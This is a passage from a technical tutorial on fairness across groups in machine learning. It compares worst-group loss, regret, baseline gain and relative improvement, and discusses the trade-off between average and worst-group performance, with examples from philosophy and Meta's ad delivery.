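Some groups often have a higher loss than others even when each group has its own model. One hospital's scans may be blurrier than another's, or one group's incomes may depend more on factors missing from the data. Worst-group training compares raw losses, so it cannot distinguish a group that is hard to predict from a group that the model serves badly. The alternative is to measure each group's loss against a reference point, such as the best loss the group could reach or the loss of a simple baseline. Different reference points can lead to very different models.

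### How a noisy group can take over the model

Suppose again that a model outputs a single number $t$ and that the right answer for group 1 is always 0. The right answers for group 2 now scatter around 1 with a variance of 2. Under squared error, the risks are

$$R_1(t)=t^2,\qquad R_2(t)=(t-1)^2+2.$$

Group 2's risk is lowest at $t=1$, where it equals 2. Group 2 has the higher risk for every $t$ below 1.5, so its risk is the worst-group risk there. The minimax model is therefore $t=1$, the best model for group 2 alone, with a risk of 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2.

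Regret removes the noise by subtracting each group's lowest possible risk (0 for group 1, 2 for group 2). That leaves the noise-free risks from the previous section, so the solution is again $t=0.5$. Moving from $t=1$ to $t=0.5$ cuts group 1's risk from 1 to 0.25 and raises group 2's from 2 to 2.25.

A developer who insisted on equal losses would have to choose $t=1.5$, where both risks are 2.25. Both groups do worse there than at $t=1$. Compared with $t=0.5$, group 2's risk is the same and group 1's is nine times as high.

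Smaller noise also matters. If its variance is $s$ instead of 2, the minimax model is $t=(1+s)/2$ when $s<1$ and $t=1$ when $s\ge 1$. The threshold of 1 is the squared distance between the two groups' best answers. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, give the general condition for linear regression. Minimising the worst loss yields one group's own best model whenever that group's noise variance is at least as large as that model's risk on every other group.

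*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows the same effect with only two candidate models. One source always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate both means, 0.1 and 0.5, with one number, and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.6. The worst squared error is 0.29 for the first candidate and 0.26 for the second, so worst-loss training selects 0.6, even though 0.3 is a reasonable compromise and 0.6 is far from 0.1. The worst regret is 0.03 for the first candidate and 0.21 for the second, so minimizing worst regret selects 0.3.

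Sometimes the noise comes from how an institution collected the data. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups of patients come from the same population but one had extra tests, the best possible loss for the group with extra tests is no higher than for the other. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose pictures came from bad cameras. Worst-loss training would make the model slightly better on those pictures but much worse on everyone else's.

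The problem is especially relevant to estimating how well a treatment works for different people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) combine such estimates from several study sites in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*. They find that minimising the worst loss tends to overfit to the noisier populations, so they minimise the worst regret instead. With squared error, their solution is a weighted average of the sites' own models, so the sites need not share individual records.

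### Group-balanced and group-skewed frontiers

Before choosing a measure, a developer can check whether raw loss would cause this problem. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, compare two groups' errors under each group's best model. The frontier is *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model, and *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both models. In the noisy example, groups 1 and 2 have risks of 0 and 3 under group 1's best model and 1 and 2 under group 2's, so the frontier is skewed in favour of group 1. Without the noise, the risks would be 0 and 1 under group 1's best model and 1 and 0 under group 2's, so the frontier would be balanced.

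On a balanced frontier, the group with the higher error changes somewhere between one group's best model and the other's. If the frontier has no gaps, which Liang and colleagues ensure by allowing random decisions, the two errors are equal at some point, and the model at that point is minimax. On a skewed frontier, the disadvantaged group has the higher error even under its own best model. No other model can reduce that error, so that model is minimax. Worst-group training then amounts to training on the disadvantaged group alone, with the other group's error used at most to break ties.

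Skew also determines whether closing the gap in errors can mean harming both groups. Liang and colleagues prove that, even for someone who cares about the gap as well as the errors, a change that raises both groups' errors can never be the best choice on a balanced frontier, but it can be on a skewed one. In one of their examples, a yes-or-no score matches the true outcome for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score is best for both groups and gives errors of 1/4 and 1/3. Their numbers imply that only rules that ignore the score make the errors equal, and these rules raise both errors to 1/2, an extreme case of levelling down.

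Skew is likely when the inputs are more informative about one group than the other. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. If the model knows each person's group, one model can be best for both groups, so the frontier is also skewed unless the groups' lowest errors are equal. Balance is more likely when different inputs matter for different groups. Fallah and colleagues show that, in linear regression with two groups, the frontier is balanced if the groups' noise levels are similar enough.

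The check is to train one model on each group and test both models on both groups. If the same group has the higher loss under both models, minimizing the worst-group raw loss will fit the model to that group.

### Four measures and their assumptions

Let $R_i^*$ be the lowest risk that the chosen kind of model could reach on group $i$ alone, and let $f_0$ be a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average label. The difference $R_i(f_0)-R_i^*$ is the group's possible improvement.

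| Measure | Training objective | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | $\min_f\max_i R_i(f)$ | All groups could reach about the same loss |
| Gain over a baseline | $\max_f\min_i\,[R_i(f_0)-R_i(f)]$ | The baseline is a fair starting point and the groups have similar amounts to gain |
| Regret | $\min_f\max_i\,[R_i(f)-R_i^*]$ | A unit of avoidable loss matters equally in every group |
| Relative improvement | $\max_f\min_i\,\dfrac{R_i(f_0)-R_i(f)}{R_i(f_0)-R_i^*}$ | Every group should get the same share of its possible improvement, even if that improvement is tiny |

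Group DRO uses raw loss as its objective. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) proposed measuring the gain over a baseline in linear regression. Mo and colleagues explain that in this setting the gain is the variance the model explains in each group, so researchers call the method maximin explained variance. Agarwal and Zhang studied regret for a single training distribution that may shift, and Mo and colleagues studied it for data that come in groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proposed relative improvement, the newest of the four measures.

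The calibrated objective from the previous section, $\max_i\{R_i(f)-r_i\}$, covers gain as well as raw loss and regret. For gain, the calibration term $r_i$ is the baseline's risk. Relative improvement also changes the scale. It equals one minus the ratio of the group's regret to its possible improvement, so the same regret counts for more in a group with little room to improve.

To compare all four, we need to add an input to the noisy example. Suppose the label is a slope times an input $x$, plus noise, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The best slope is 1 for group 1, which has no noise, and 2 for group 2, whose noise has variance 2. A model with slope $1+t$ then has the risks $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2+2$ from before. The baseline ignores the input, so its slope is 0 and its risks are 1 and 6. The possible improvement is 1 for group 1 and 4 for group 2.

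| Measure | Best $t$ | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Share of possible improvement, group 1 | Share of possible improvement, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Gain over a baseline | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 75% | 94% |
| Relative improvement | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.44 | 89% | 89% |

Under raw loss, group 1 does no better than with a model that ignores the input. Under the gain measure, group 2 has no influence. Group 1 can gain at most 1, and group 2 always gains more than that from the models in question, so the smallest gain is always group 1's. Regret and relative improvement both give compromises, but relative improvement gives group 1 a better result than regret does because group 1 has less to gain.

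### Where regret goes wrong

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which raw loss arguably leads to the better choice. There are three models, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ |

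Regret favours B over C, even though B more than doubles group 2's loss and reduces group 1's loss by a negligible amount. The cause is model A, which is perfect for group 1 and terrible for group 2. No acceptable shared model comes close to A's performance on group 1, but A still sets that group's reference point. Agarwal and Zhang suggest this can happen in practice when the groups' best models are very different, possibly because of overfitting.

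One unusual group can also change the model a lot. Mo and colleagues show that, in linear regression where the inputs vary in the same way in every group, the model with the lowest worst regret lies at the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the groups' best models. With a single slope, that centre is midway between the lowest and highest of the groups' best slopes. If nine hospitals have a best slope of 0 and a tenth has a best slope of 1, the model's slope is 0.5, the same as if five hospitals had a best slope of 0 and five had a best slope of 1.

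Han and colleagues object mainly that regret counts a unit of loss equally in groups with very different amounts to gain. They predicted the logarithm of income from age for full-time workers in North Dakota, using a 2018 census survey. The groups were white and non-white workers, and the baseline always predicted the mean. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the worst regret captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were therefore worse than under the baseline. Using relative improvement instead captured 57% for each group.

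The negative figure is large partly because the divisor is small. If the possible improvement is 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret gives gains of −0.74 and 8.2, and relative improvement gives 0.57 and 5.7. Switching to relative improvement raises the average white worker's gain by 1.3 and lowers the average non-white worker's by 2.5. Whether that is fairer depends on whether errors matter by their size or by the share of them a group could have avoided.

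North Dakota is also an extreme case. Han and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two groups' possible improvements for 400 combinations of a state, an input and a division by sex or race. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80, and in 26% of the combinations one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. The differences often shrank when the model used more inputs. With age, education, marital status and householder status together, the ratio for race was 0.32 in North Dakota and 1.14 in California.

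Relative improvement can fail in the opposite way. Suppose group 1's best slope in the worked example is 0.1 instead of 1, so its possible improvement is only 0.01, while group 2's is still 4. Equal relative improvement then requires a slope of about 0.19, which gives each group 18% of its possible improvement. Group 2 gains only 0.73 of a possible 4, because a larger slope would reduce group 1's gain, which is less than 0.002. Minimising the worst regret would instead give a slope of 1.05 and raise group 1's risk from 0.01 to 0.90. Neither compromise looks attractive, so a developer with groups like these should probably try harder to use separate models.

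### The link to bargaining

Han and colleagues compare the measures using bargaining theory, a branch of game theory about how players should share the benefits of cooperation. Each group is a player whose utility is the negative of its risk. A player's ideal outcome is the model with the lowest risk for that group, and if the players cannot agree, they all get the baseline. Each of the four measures corresponds to a known solution of the bargaining problem, and game theorists have worked out which axioms each solution satisfies.

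| | Raw loss | Gain over a baseline | Regret | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining solution | Rawlsian | Egalitarian | Equal loss | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| Same result if one group's losses all rise by a constant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same result if one group's losses are all multiplied by a constant | No | No | No | Yes |
| No group worse off than under the baseline | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
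| Result always on the Pareto frontier | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed for two groups |

The noisy example shows why raw loss fails the test of adding a constant. Han and colleagues use the term scale invariance for the other property, that a measure stays the same when the loss is multiplied by a constant. This matters most when the groups are tasks with different units. If one task predicts hospital stays in days and another predicts waiting times in minutes, converting the days to hours changes the first task's regret but not its relative improvement. Other changes to the loss, such as taking its square root, can still change relative improvement. In the worked example, the model's relative improvements are both 89% with squared error, but they are 67% and 86% with its square root. Han and colleagues plot risk as the square root in their income example,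 so squared error could give different percentages.

The guarantee against harm holds if the baseline is one of the candidate models. The baseline has zero gain and zero relative improvement for every group, so a model that maximises the smallest gain or relative improvement across groups cannot do worse than the baseline on any group.

With two groups, relative improvement is the only measure that satisfies four axioms: Pareto optimality, equal treatment of the groups, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity means that a richer class of models does not harm a group, provided that the baseline's risks and the other group's best risk stay the same. If a larger network greatly lowers one group's best risk, the other group may still lose. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, satisfies the first three axioms but not individual monotonicity.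 When relative improvement gives every group the same gain, it satisfies a stronger version, in which a richer class never harms any group as long as the baseline is unchanged. Regret satisfies a similar version if every group's best risk stays the same.

With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four axioms. Han and colleagues therefore weaken individual monotonicity and break ties by raising the lowest relative improvement first, then the second lowest, and so on. Their theory assumes a convex loss, and they leave open how to extend it to networks with more parameters than the data require.

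They do not claim that one measure is best everywhere, and advise developers to choose a measure based on which axioms matter to them. Relative improvement is the natural choice for tasks with different units. Regret shows the actual size of the harm when groups share a unit, such as days of delay or dollars of error. Raw loss is reasonable when separate models, one for each group, reach about the same loss.

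### What depends on the baseline

Raw loss and regret do not need a baseline, but gain and relative improvement can select quite different models when the baseline changes. Suppose the baseline in the worked example is an old model with a slope of 3 instead of one that ignores the input. Its risks are 4 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, so the possible improvements are now 4 and 1. The gain measure now selects group 2's best model ($t=1$) instead of group 1's ($t=0$). Relative improvement moves from $t=1/3$ to $t=2/3$, and regret stays at $t=0.5$.

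The gain measure also pulls the model towards the baseline. Mo and colleagues consider two groups with slopes of 1 and −1, for which both regret and gain give a slope of 0. If both groups' slopes rise by 3, to 4 and 2, the regret solution rises to 3, but the gain solution rises only to 2, the group slope nearest the baseline. If the input carries no information about the label in one group, that group cannot gain, so the gain solution is the baseline itself, however much the other groups could have gained. Relative improvement is then undefined, because the group's possible improvement is zero.

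Han and colleagues recommend a baseline that does not use the inputs, such as the overall mean in regression or the overall rate of positive labels in classification, though they also allow an existing model that uses fewer inputs. They advise against a pooled ERM model because it is already a compromise between the groups, so the gap between it and a group's best model no longer measures how much the inputs can improve predictions for that group. The mix of the data can still affect the result when the baseline is the overall mean, because that mean lies closer to the mean of the larger group.

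### Słowik and Bottou's procedure

Subtracting each group's best loss can also hide a problem. If a group's data are poor, its best loss will be high, and a model with zero regret may still be useless to that group. Słowik and Bottou therefore put a human judgement before the calibrated training:

1. Identify the groups that the model might serve badly.
2. For each group separately, find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach.
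3. Decide whether those results are acceptable. If they are not, find out why and fix the data or the model first.
4. Train one model for all the groups, using the separate results as calibration terms, so that no group does much worse than it could alone.
5. Deploy the model on a trial basis and inspect the examples it handles worst. If they reveal a group that nobody had considered, add it and start again.

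Step 4 uses their reweighting algorithm from the previous section, but a group's weight depends on how far its loss exceeds its calibration term. The simplest form of the algorithm adds another copy of the worst group's data to the training set each round. They note that the shared model may need to be larger than any of the separate ones.

The calibration terms do not have to equal the best losses. A developer can lower a group's term to favour that group, perhaps because its members have stopped using a product that served them badly. These choices are value judgements, so developers should record the terms and the reasons for them.

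Słowik and Bottou call the procedure "simple but costly". With $k$ groups, it takes at least $k$ extra training runs, and more if the developer has to tune each model. For large language models, it may only be practical to get references from much smaller models.

### When a group is too small to find its best loss

The best achievable loss for a group is unknown, and an estimate from a small sample can be too low or too high. A flexible model can fit a few examples almost perfectly, so its training loss is far too low an estimate. If that loss is near zero, subtracting it leaves the raw loss almost unchanged. Loss on held-out examples is usually too high an estimate, because a model trained on little data is usually worse than the best possible model for the group. The shared model can then appear to do as well as possible on the group even when its loss there is well above the best achievable.

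In the noisy example, a reference for group 1 that is too high by 0.2 moves the calibrated solution from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.6$ and raises group 1's risk from 0.25 to 0.36. If both groups' references were too high by 0.2, the solution would not change. Konti and colleagues prove more generally that errors in the references affect the solution only through how much they differ between groups. Unequal sample sizes are a particular concern because they can make the errors differ.

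Słowik and Bottou suggest borrowing data from the other groups. The developer trains on the small group at full weight and on the others at a lower weight, choosing the lower weight that gives the best validation result on the small group. This can bring the reference closer to the small group's true best loss, but the developer still needs enough held-out examples to measure the validation result reliably.

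Konti and colleagues use *nested cross-validation*. They divide each group's data into several parts and hold out each part in turn. They use a second round of cross-validation on the remaining data to choose a type of model, then train that model on the same data. The held-out part plays no role in the choice, which keeps the estimate from being too optimistic. With five parts at each level and three types of model, this takes 80 training runs per group. That is feasible for small models on tables of clinical data but not for large networks. The team used a simpler method on one of its datasets.

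Konti and colleagues then lower each reference by a safety margin based on how much the average held-out loss varies when they resample the data. The margin is larger for small groups, so training gives those groups more weight when their best loss is uncertain. They describe the margin as a heuristic, not a guarantee.

Agarwal and Zhang correct in the opposite direction, giving small groups less weight. They divide each group's regret by a factor that is larger for groups the training data represent less well. If one model is best for every group, each group's guarantee then depends on its own data rather than on that of the worst-represented group. But if the groups conflict, a small group may end up with a larger regret. The rescaling suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid fitting noise, while one who worries about neglecting small groups has more reason to use the safety margin.

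Regret has one statistical advantage over raw loss. When two models make predictions for the same examples, much of the label noise affects both losses equally and cancels in the difference. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with squared error and a convex class of models, the worst regret can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, if some model is nearly best for every group. Under the same conditions, the worst-case loss of a model trained on raw loss can approach its optimum no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Developers checking a small group get this benefit if they test the shared model and the group's own model on the same held-out examples.

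## Choosing how much average performance to give up

After choosing how to measure performance on each group, a developer still has to decide how much worse the average may get to help the worst-served group. Minimax training puts no limit on that increase. Suppose group 1 is 90% of the population and group 2 is 10%, and their risks under the current model are 0.10 and 0.40. Another model has a risk of 0.39 on both groups. A minimax developer would switch to it because it lowers the worst-group risk by 0.01, but the average risk would triple, from $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.40=0.13$ to 0.39. If the risks are error rates, then among 10,000 people the switch would prevent 10 errors in group 2 and add 2,610 in group 1.

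Few people would defend that switch, but many would accept a slightly worse average for a large gain to group 2. Several objectives between the average and the maximum can distinguish these two cases. The formulas below use raw risks, but a developer can use regret instead.

### Power means

The weighted *power mean* of the group risks is

$$M_p(f)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,R_i(f)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

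At $p=1$, $M_p$ is the mixture risk. As $p$ grows, the largest risks dominate the sum and $M_p$ approaches the worst-group risk. The bound on each group's risk, $R_i\le M_p/w_i^{1/p}$, also tightens. For a group with weight 0.01, the risk can be at most 100 times the objective at $p=1$, 10 times at $p=2$, and about 3 times at $p=4$.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed an equivalent objective called q-fair federated learning:

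$$\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w_i}{q+1}R_i(f)^{q+1}.$$

This objective has the same solution as the power mean with $p=q+1$. Its gradient is $\sum_i w_iR_i^q\nabla R_i$, so training multiplies each group's weight by its current risk raised to the power $q$. In the example, group 2's risk is four times group 1's. Group 2 therefore has one ninth of group 1's weight at $q=0$, four ninths at $q=1$ and about 1.8 times group 1's weight at $q=2$. The extra weight shrinks as group 2's risk falls.

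Power means also have a theoretical justification. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that they are the only measures of a population's total harm, or "malfare", that satisfy a short list of axioms. For example, more harm to any group must increase the total, a group whose risk is the same under two options must not affect how those options rank, and doubling every risk must double the total. A further fairness axiom requires that the total not rise when every group's risk moves closer to an unchanged average. Power means satisfy this axiom only if $p\ge1$. With $p=1/2$ and equal weights, risks of 0.10 and 0.40 would give a total of 0.225, while two risks of 0.25 would give 0.25, so the unequal risks would count as less harmful even though the average is the same.

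The maximum is the limit of this family, but it violates the first axiom. If group 2's risk is 0.40, group 1's risk can rise from 0.10 to 0.39 without changing the maximum.

The axioms do not determine the value of $p$. The table shows how different values affect the scores of the two models above and of a compromise model that might be available in another problem. Lower scores are better.

| Objective | Current model (0.10, 0.40) | Compromise (0.15, 0.20) | Equal risks (0.39, 0.39) |
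|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p=1$) | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.390 |
| $p=2$ | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.390 |
| $p=10$ | 0.318 | 0.166 | 0.390 |
| $p=100$ | 0.391 | 0.195 | 0.390 |
| Maximum | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.390 |

The compromise already beats the current model at $p=2$. The model with equal risks beats it only when $p$ is above about 91, or above about 27 if the two groups have equal weight. We can therefore use a moderate $p$ to accept the reasonable trade without also accepting the extreme one.

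The drawback is that $p$ is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used values of $q$ from 0.001 to 5 on different datasets. They suggest training with several values and comparing the resulting models on validation data.

### Caps on the worst group or on the average

A cap is easier to explain to people who do not work with the formulas. Diana and colleagues minimise the average risk subject to a limit $\gamma$ on every group:

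$$\min_f\sum_i w_iR_i(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(f)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } i.$$

No model can meet a cap $\gamma$ on worst-group risk that is below the minimax risk, and a cap above the worst-group risk of the best average model changes nothing. Between those values, the algorithm weights each group by its population share $w_i$ plus an extra term $\lambda_i$, which starts at zero. In each round it trains a model with these weights, then raises $\lambda_i$ for groups whose risk is above $\gamma$ and lowers it, though never below zero, for groups whose risk is below $\gamma$. The final policy picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

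The sum of the extra weights is roughly the rate at which the average risk would fall if the developer loosened the cap. In the example, if the developer can randomise between the two models, that rate is 26, because lowering the worst-group risk by 0.01 raises the average by 0.26. Tightening the cap from 0.40, which allows the current model, to 0.39 forces the switch. Anyone who sets a cap should therefore check the average risk under slightly tighter and slightly looser ones.

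The reverse approach is to minimise the worst-group risk while limiting the average:

$$\min_f\max_i R_i(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_iR_i(f)\le(1+\epsilon)A^*,$$

where $A^*$ is the lowest average risk that any allowed model can reach. With $\epsilon=0.005$, the average in the example may rise from 0.13 to 0.13065. The developer could then use the equal-risk model for only one case in 400. A complete switch would need $\epsilon=2$, and the compromise in the table needs about 0.19.

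Capping worst-group risk and capping average risk lead to models on the same trade-off curve, so the choice depends on which limit the developer can justify. A hospital may have a minimum standard that every patient group must receive, which gives it a cap on worst-group risk. A company replacing a working product may know how much average quality its users would tolerate losing, which gives it a cap on average risk.

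Some worst-group measures have to be traded off against overall error. For example, a classifier that always predicts "no" has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's false positive rate alone gives a useless model. Diana and colleagues instead minimise overall error while capping the worst group's false positive rate.

### What the trade-off costs in practice

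Diana and colleagues plotted early trade-off curves for small tabular datasets, using the training data. When a developer can randomise between models, each further reduction of the same size in worst-group risk raises the average risk by at least as much as the one before. On COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and lowering the cap to zero raised the error to 0.44.

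Another experiment involved predicting violent crime in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Minimax training lowered the highest squared error for any group to just under 0.02, but it raised the error for communities where white residents were the largest group from 0.005 to nearly the same level.

Li and colleagues treated each device in a network as a group, and improved accuracy on the worst groups with a much smaller loss in average accuracy. On data from vehicle sensors, raising $q$ from 0 to 5 increased accuracy on the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy on the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and the average hardly changed. On synthetic data, accuracy on the worst tenth rose by 12 points, while the average fell by about 2.

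They also repeated Mohri and colleagues' census experiment. With a suitable $q$, test accuracy on doctorate holders was 74.1%, compared with 73.0% for worst-group training, and average accuracy was almost the same. The 1.1-point difference is within the variation between runs, but it suggests that a developer can sometimes stop short of full worst-group training without lowering the worst group's accuracy on new data.

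*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the loss of average performance when choosing system prompts, the standing instructions that a large language model receives before a user's question. The method doesn't retrain the model. Xu and colleagues started with 55 prompts and asked medical and consumer-finance questions in 24 ways, varying features such as the language and the user's apparent knowledge. A language model scored each answer on three measures of quality, which gave 72 combinations of measure and phrasing. The researchers then chose a probability for each prompt to make the worst of the 72 average scores as good as possible, while keeping the overall mean within 0.5% of the best single prompt's. Both requirements are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program finds the exact solution.

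They chose the prompts on 20 questions per subject and tested them on 40 others. The table averages the test results over five models and two subjects. Lower scores are better. The "worst quarter" is the 18 worst combinations.

| Selection method | Overall mean | Worst quarter | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| One prompt, best average | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
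| One prompt, best worst case | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Mixture, best worst case | 1.87 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| Mixture, best worst case with capped mean | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.17 |

Most of the improvement in the worst score came from adding the prompt with the best average. The capped mixture improved it by about another 1.7% without making the mean worse. Removing the cap made the mean worse and did not improve the worst score on new questions, perhaps because the uncapped mixture fitted peculiarities of the 20 selection questions. The cap is enforced only on those 20 questions, and in the finance test of one model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the capped mixture's mean was 1.6% worse than the best single prompt's.

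In these experiments, some of the improvement for the worst group came with little or no loss in average performance. A developer can look for such gains by training or selecting models at several values of $q$, $\gamma$ or $\epsilon$ and plotting average performance against worst-group performance on held-out data. Once those gains run out, how much average performance to give up for the worst group is a moral choice.

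### The average, the worst-off and priority

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about a similar choice for society. Both imagined people choosing their society's principles without knowing which position they would occupy in it.

Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that such people would maximise their expected utility, which means maximising the average if they are equally likely to be anyone. In the two-group example, a person would choose between an expected risk of 0.13 and a certain risk of 0.39. Harsanyi also argues that Rawls's *maximin* principle, which makes the worst position as good as possible, leads to absurd decisions, and switching to the equal-risk model looks like one. His argument supports weighting groups by their share of the people affected, which may differ from their share of the training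 data.

Rawls denied that people in this position would have a basis for assigning probabilities. Gray's lecture slides, *Harsanyi and Rawls*, list further reasons supporting Rawls: the decision is important enough to justify caution, a rational person need not care only about maximizing wealth or power, and his rule needs less information about utility. The rule requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much.

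Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out to represent people as autonomous and as owing one another reciprocity, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. If Moehler is right, knowing the group proportions, as developers often do, does not settle the matter in Harsanyi's favour. Even if group 2 is known to be 10% of the population, its members can still object that other people's good results do not compensate them for bad ones.

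In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a position between the two. He distinguishes the belief that inequality is bad in itself from the belief that people who are worse off should have priority. On the second, the *priority view*, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of what other people have. The q-fair objective has this structure because the multiplier on a group's weight depends only on that group's risk. It can justify a moderate loss to group 1 for a large gain to group 2, but it does not justify every loss to group 1 that produces a gain for group 2.

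Priority can also depend on relative position. Buchak's *Relative Priority* argues that the good of the relatively worse-off counts for more, although inequality is not bad in itself. A model's objective could reflect this by giving a weight of 0.7 to whichever of two groups has the higher risk and 0.3 to the other. The minimax objective is the extreme case, which puts all the weight on the highest risk. Neither version of priority specifies how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism* notes that philosophers dispute prioritarianism's supposed advantages over its rivals.

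All these arguments are about how well people's lives go, and a group's risk is a poor measure of that. In the census experiment, the worst-served group was people with doctorates, and few people would consider them society's worst-off. Parfit also assumes that each unit in his examples is an equal benefit. Classification errors can differ in how much harm they do, as a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan do, so a developer who relies on these arguments should first weight errors by their harm.

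### Why minimax does not mean equality

Parfit's best-known argument is the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, then making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in one respect, even though nobody gains. Most people find that hard to accept. Egalitarians can reply that they also value people being well off, and that this usually outweighs the gain in equality, so most of them would also oppose levelling down in practice. Parfit calls holding both values pluralist egalitarianism and points out that it offers no principled way to weigh them.

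A rule that only requires equal risks has no such safeguard. It would rank a model with risks of 0.40 and 0.40 above one with 0.10 and 0.40. The minimax rule treats the two as tied, because group 2's risk is 0.40 in both. In the opening example, however, switching to the equal-risk model lowers group 2's risk by 0.01. The objection to that switch, which comes from Harsanyi's side of the argument, is how much average performance it gives up.

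Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe how levelling down could happen in cancer screening. In their example, a system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify uncertain Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary checks. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. That makes the rates equal, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

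Common fairness methods encourage lowering performance for the better-served group because they select the most accurate model that satisfies equality. Changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing decisions on more confident cases in only one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with three definitions of equality. Each time, the figure for the worse-served group rose and the figure for the better-served group fell. The test did not establish whether the gains required the losses. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which hides such losses.

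Diana and colleagues compared a minimax model with an equal-error model on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under the minimax model. They were all between 0.38 and 0.39 under the equal-error model, so every group did worse.

### Levelling down in Meta's advert delivery

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how its platforms delivered housing adverts. Meta agreed to make the people who saw each advert more similar, by race and gender, to the audience eligible to see it. The settlement measures the gap between each group's share of an advert's *impressions* (the times it appears on someone's screen) and that group's share of the eligible audience. For 81% of adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the gap by estimated race must be no more than 10%.

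*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta can meet these terms by showing adverts to fewer people. Repeated impressions can also hide unequal access. If 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, each group gets half the impressions.

The researchers ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical adverts, one with Meta's correction and one without, spending up to \$20 on each. They activated the correction by labelling adverts for other products as housing adverts. In all 18 tests of race, the racial gap exceeded 10% without the correction and was below 10% with it. But the corrected adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached.

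They looked more closely at an advert for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. In four of six comparisons by race or gender, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups. The campaigns were small, and the two in each pair had to use different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so the exact figures may not apply to large housing campaigns.

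Equality was possible with a smaller loss of reach. The researchers also split the same \$20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, the split reached more people of each race and gender than Meta's correction did. The researchers recommend measuring the number of people reached, and they also propose, among other things, a rule that the correction must not reduce total impressions. This would add a cap on the loss of average performance to the target for equality.

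### Protecting the other groups

The minimax rule does not require levelling down, but it does not always prevent it either. Consider three models for three equally large groups:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

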